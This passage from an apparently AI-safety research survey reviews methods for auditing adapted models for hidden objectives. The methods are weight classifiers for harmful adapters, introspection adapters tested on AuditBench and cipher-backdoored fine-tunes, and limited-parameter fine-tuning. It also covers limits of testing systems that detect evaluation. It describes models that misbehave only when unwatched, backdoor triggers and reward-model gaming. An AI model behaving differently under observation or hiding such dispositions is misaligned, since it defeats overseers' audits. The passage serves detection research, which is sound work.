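For each adapted matrix, Paul calculated the size of the update, how its strength was spread over different directions, and how closely those directions matched the average harmless adapter. Paul then trained a simple classifier on these measurements to tell the groups apart. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.50.

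The classifier scored 1.00 in every comparison between groups, including the one between the two kinds of DPO adapter, but the test sets had only two to five adapters per group. The harmless adapters were also trained with a different method, so the classifier could have distinguished them from the DPO adapters by method instead of objective. The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids this problem. However, the adapters within each group shared a random seed and differed mainly in training length, so the classifier may have learned to recognise two datasets rather than two objectives.

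The classifier, trained to separate harmless adapters from DPO ones, failed completely on adapters built from activation directions. It rated every one of them as less suspicious than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. But these adapters had broken the model, which produced only repetitive nonsense, so the result may be weak evidence about its performance on working adapters made by other methods.

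The link to behaviour was weaker. Models trained to prefer harmful responses complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the harmless group and 15.3% for those trained to be unhelpful. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's suspicion score and harmful compliance was 0.72, but Paul notes that this mostly reflects the difference between harmless and DPO adapters. Even a reliable classifier of this kind would identify only what an adapter was trained on, which may differ from what the composed system pursues.

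### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They first gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B hundreds of known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or making errors only when asked to correct spelling. They then froze each copy's behaviour adapter and trained one shared LoRA adapter on all the copies to produce the descriptions. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

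They then tried the adapter on models unlike those it was trained on. On the 56 models of AuditBench, an automated investigator succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The lead is modest, since the AuditBench paper had reported 58.0% for its best tool. The adapter correctly described 50 of the 56 models at least some of the time.

The researchers also tested nine models that someone could have corrupted through a commercial fine-tuning service. These models answered harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. The method detected the problem at least once in seven of them, but its output described a willingness to comply with harmful requests without mentioning the cipher.

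The hardest case here was the Llama model trained to score well with an imaginary reward model. With the introspection adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. The answers never mentioned the aim that was supposed to unite these behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. This omission is hard to interpret because the evidence that the model had acquired such a general aim is weak.

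With the introspection adapter attached, a model often reports behaviours that the adapter was trained to report but the model doesn't have, especially if it is the original model. The adapter is also less sensitive to behaviours that were in the model before introspection training began. For two AuditBench behaviours, the rates of correct reports were 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added later, but 8% and 10% when it was there from the start. The adapter may therefore miss an unwanted disposition that a frozen part already contains. Its reports are best used to suggest what to test, because adding the adapter creates a different composed system from the one that users run.

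### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

In November 2026 researchers proposed looking for hidden behaviours by trying to teach them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, typically 3% to 25%. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context to pick it up more fully than one that does not. Their measure is

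$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

Researchers compare the result with control models or with unrelated behaviours. The fraction of parameters they train matters, because no model learns anything if it is too small, while training all the parameters lets every model learn.

The researchers first built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their responses, along with five well-behaved controls. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt did not distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the parameters separated all five versions from their controls. When the researchers compared each version's behaviour with the other four behaviours, the method identified four of the five. It failed for laziness, which meant completing only part of a list, because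 all five versions struggled to learn it.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related to each hidden behaviour but not identical to it. The researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, which makes this test easier. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

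Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it cannot find a behaviour that nobody has thought of, and it does not identify the context that triggers the behaviour. It detects a readiness to behave in a certain way, which the model may have without any objective behind it.

### How much confidence a finite test can support

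No finite set of tests can prove that an objective is unchanged. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states formally that if two hypotheses about a system give the same probabilities for every possible test result, no rule based on those results can tell them apart, even if they predict different behaviour elsewhere. This is particularly dangerous when a system can detect signs that it is being tested. For example, a router might respond to the tidy wording of test prompts and call a different module in real use. The test results would be the same whether this dependence was accidental or strategic.

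Testing is still useful despite this argument. It can reveal a reliable difference in behaviour between the old and composed systems, and a well-chosen set of situations can show that a particular new objective explains the difference better than the old one does. A clean result rules out the candidate objectives that would have produced different behaviour in the test. Santos-Grueiro describes the remaining candidates as a set of hypotheses that the test cannot distinguish. Replaying inputs recorded in real use can shrink this set, because those inputs contain fewer signs that the system is being tested.

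Tests that find no misbehaviour also put an upper bound on how often it occurs. If testers draw $n$ situations at random from real use and never see the suspected behaviour, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. With 3,000 situations, that is 0.1%, so a system that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave up to 1,000 times a day. The bound no longer holds if the mix of requests changes.

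For new conditions, the strength of the conclusion depends on how common similar conditions were before. Consider again the medical AI whose new patients take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Suppose a share $q$ of earlier patients had that blood pressure naturally, whichever treatment they received, and that their average outcomes under the two treatments were $m_1$ and $m_2$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A result by Bellot and colleagues then implies that the AI will not choose the second treatment if

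$$q\,m_1 > q\,m_2 + (1-q)$$

The last term covers the worst case, in which all the other patients would have scored 0 with the first treatment and 1 with the second at the new blood pressure. With $m_1 = 0.9$, $m_2 = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, the two sides are 0.81 and 0.28, so testers can rule out the second treatment. With $q = 0.4$, they are 0.36 and 0.68, and testers can't rule it out. The calculation assumes that the AI maximises this outcome score and has correctly learned the treatments' effects on earlier patients. Testers can therefore use it to predict what a known objective will lead to, but not to confirm that the composed system still has that objective.
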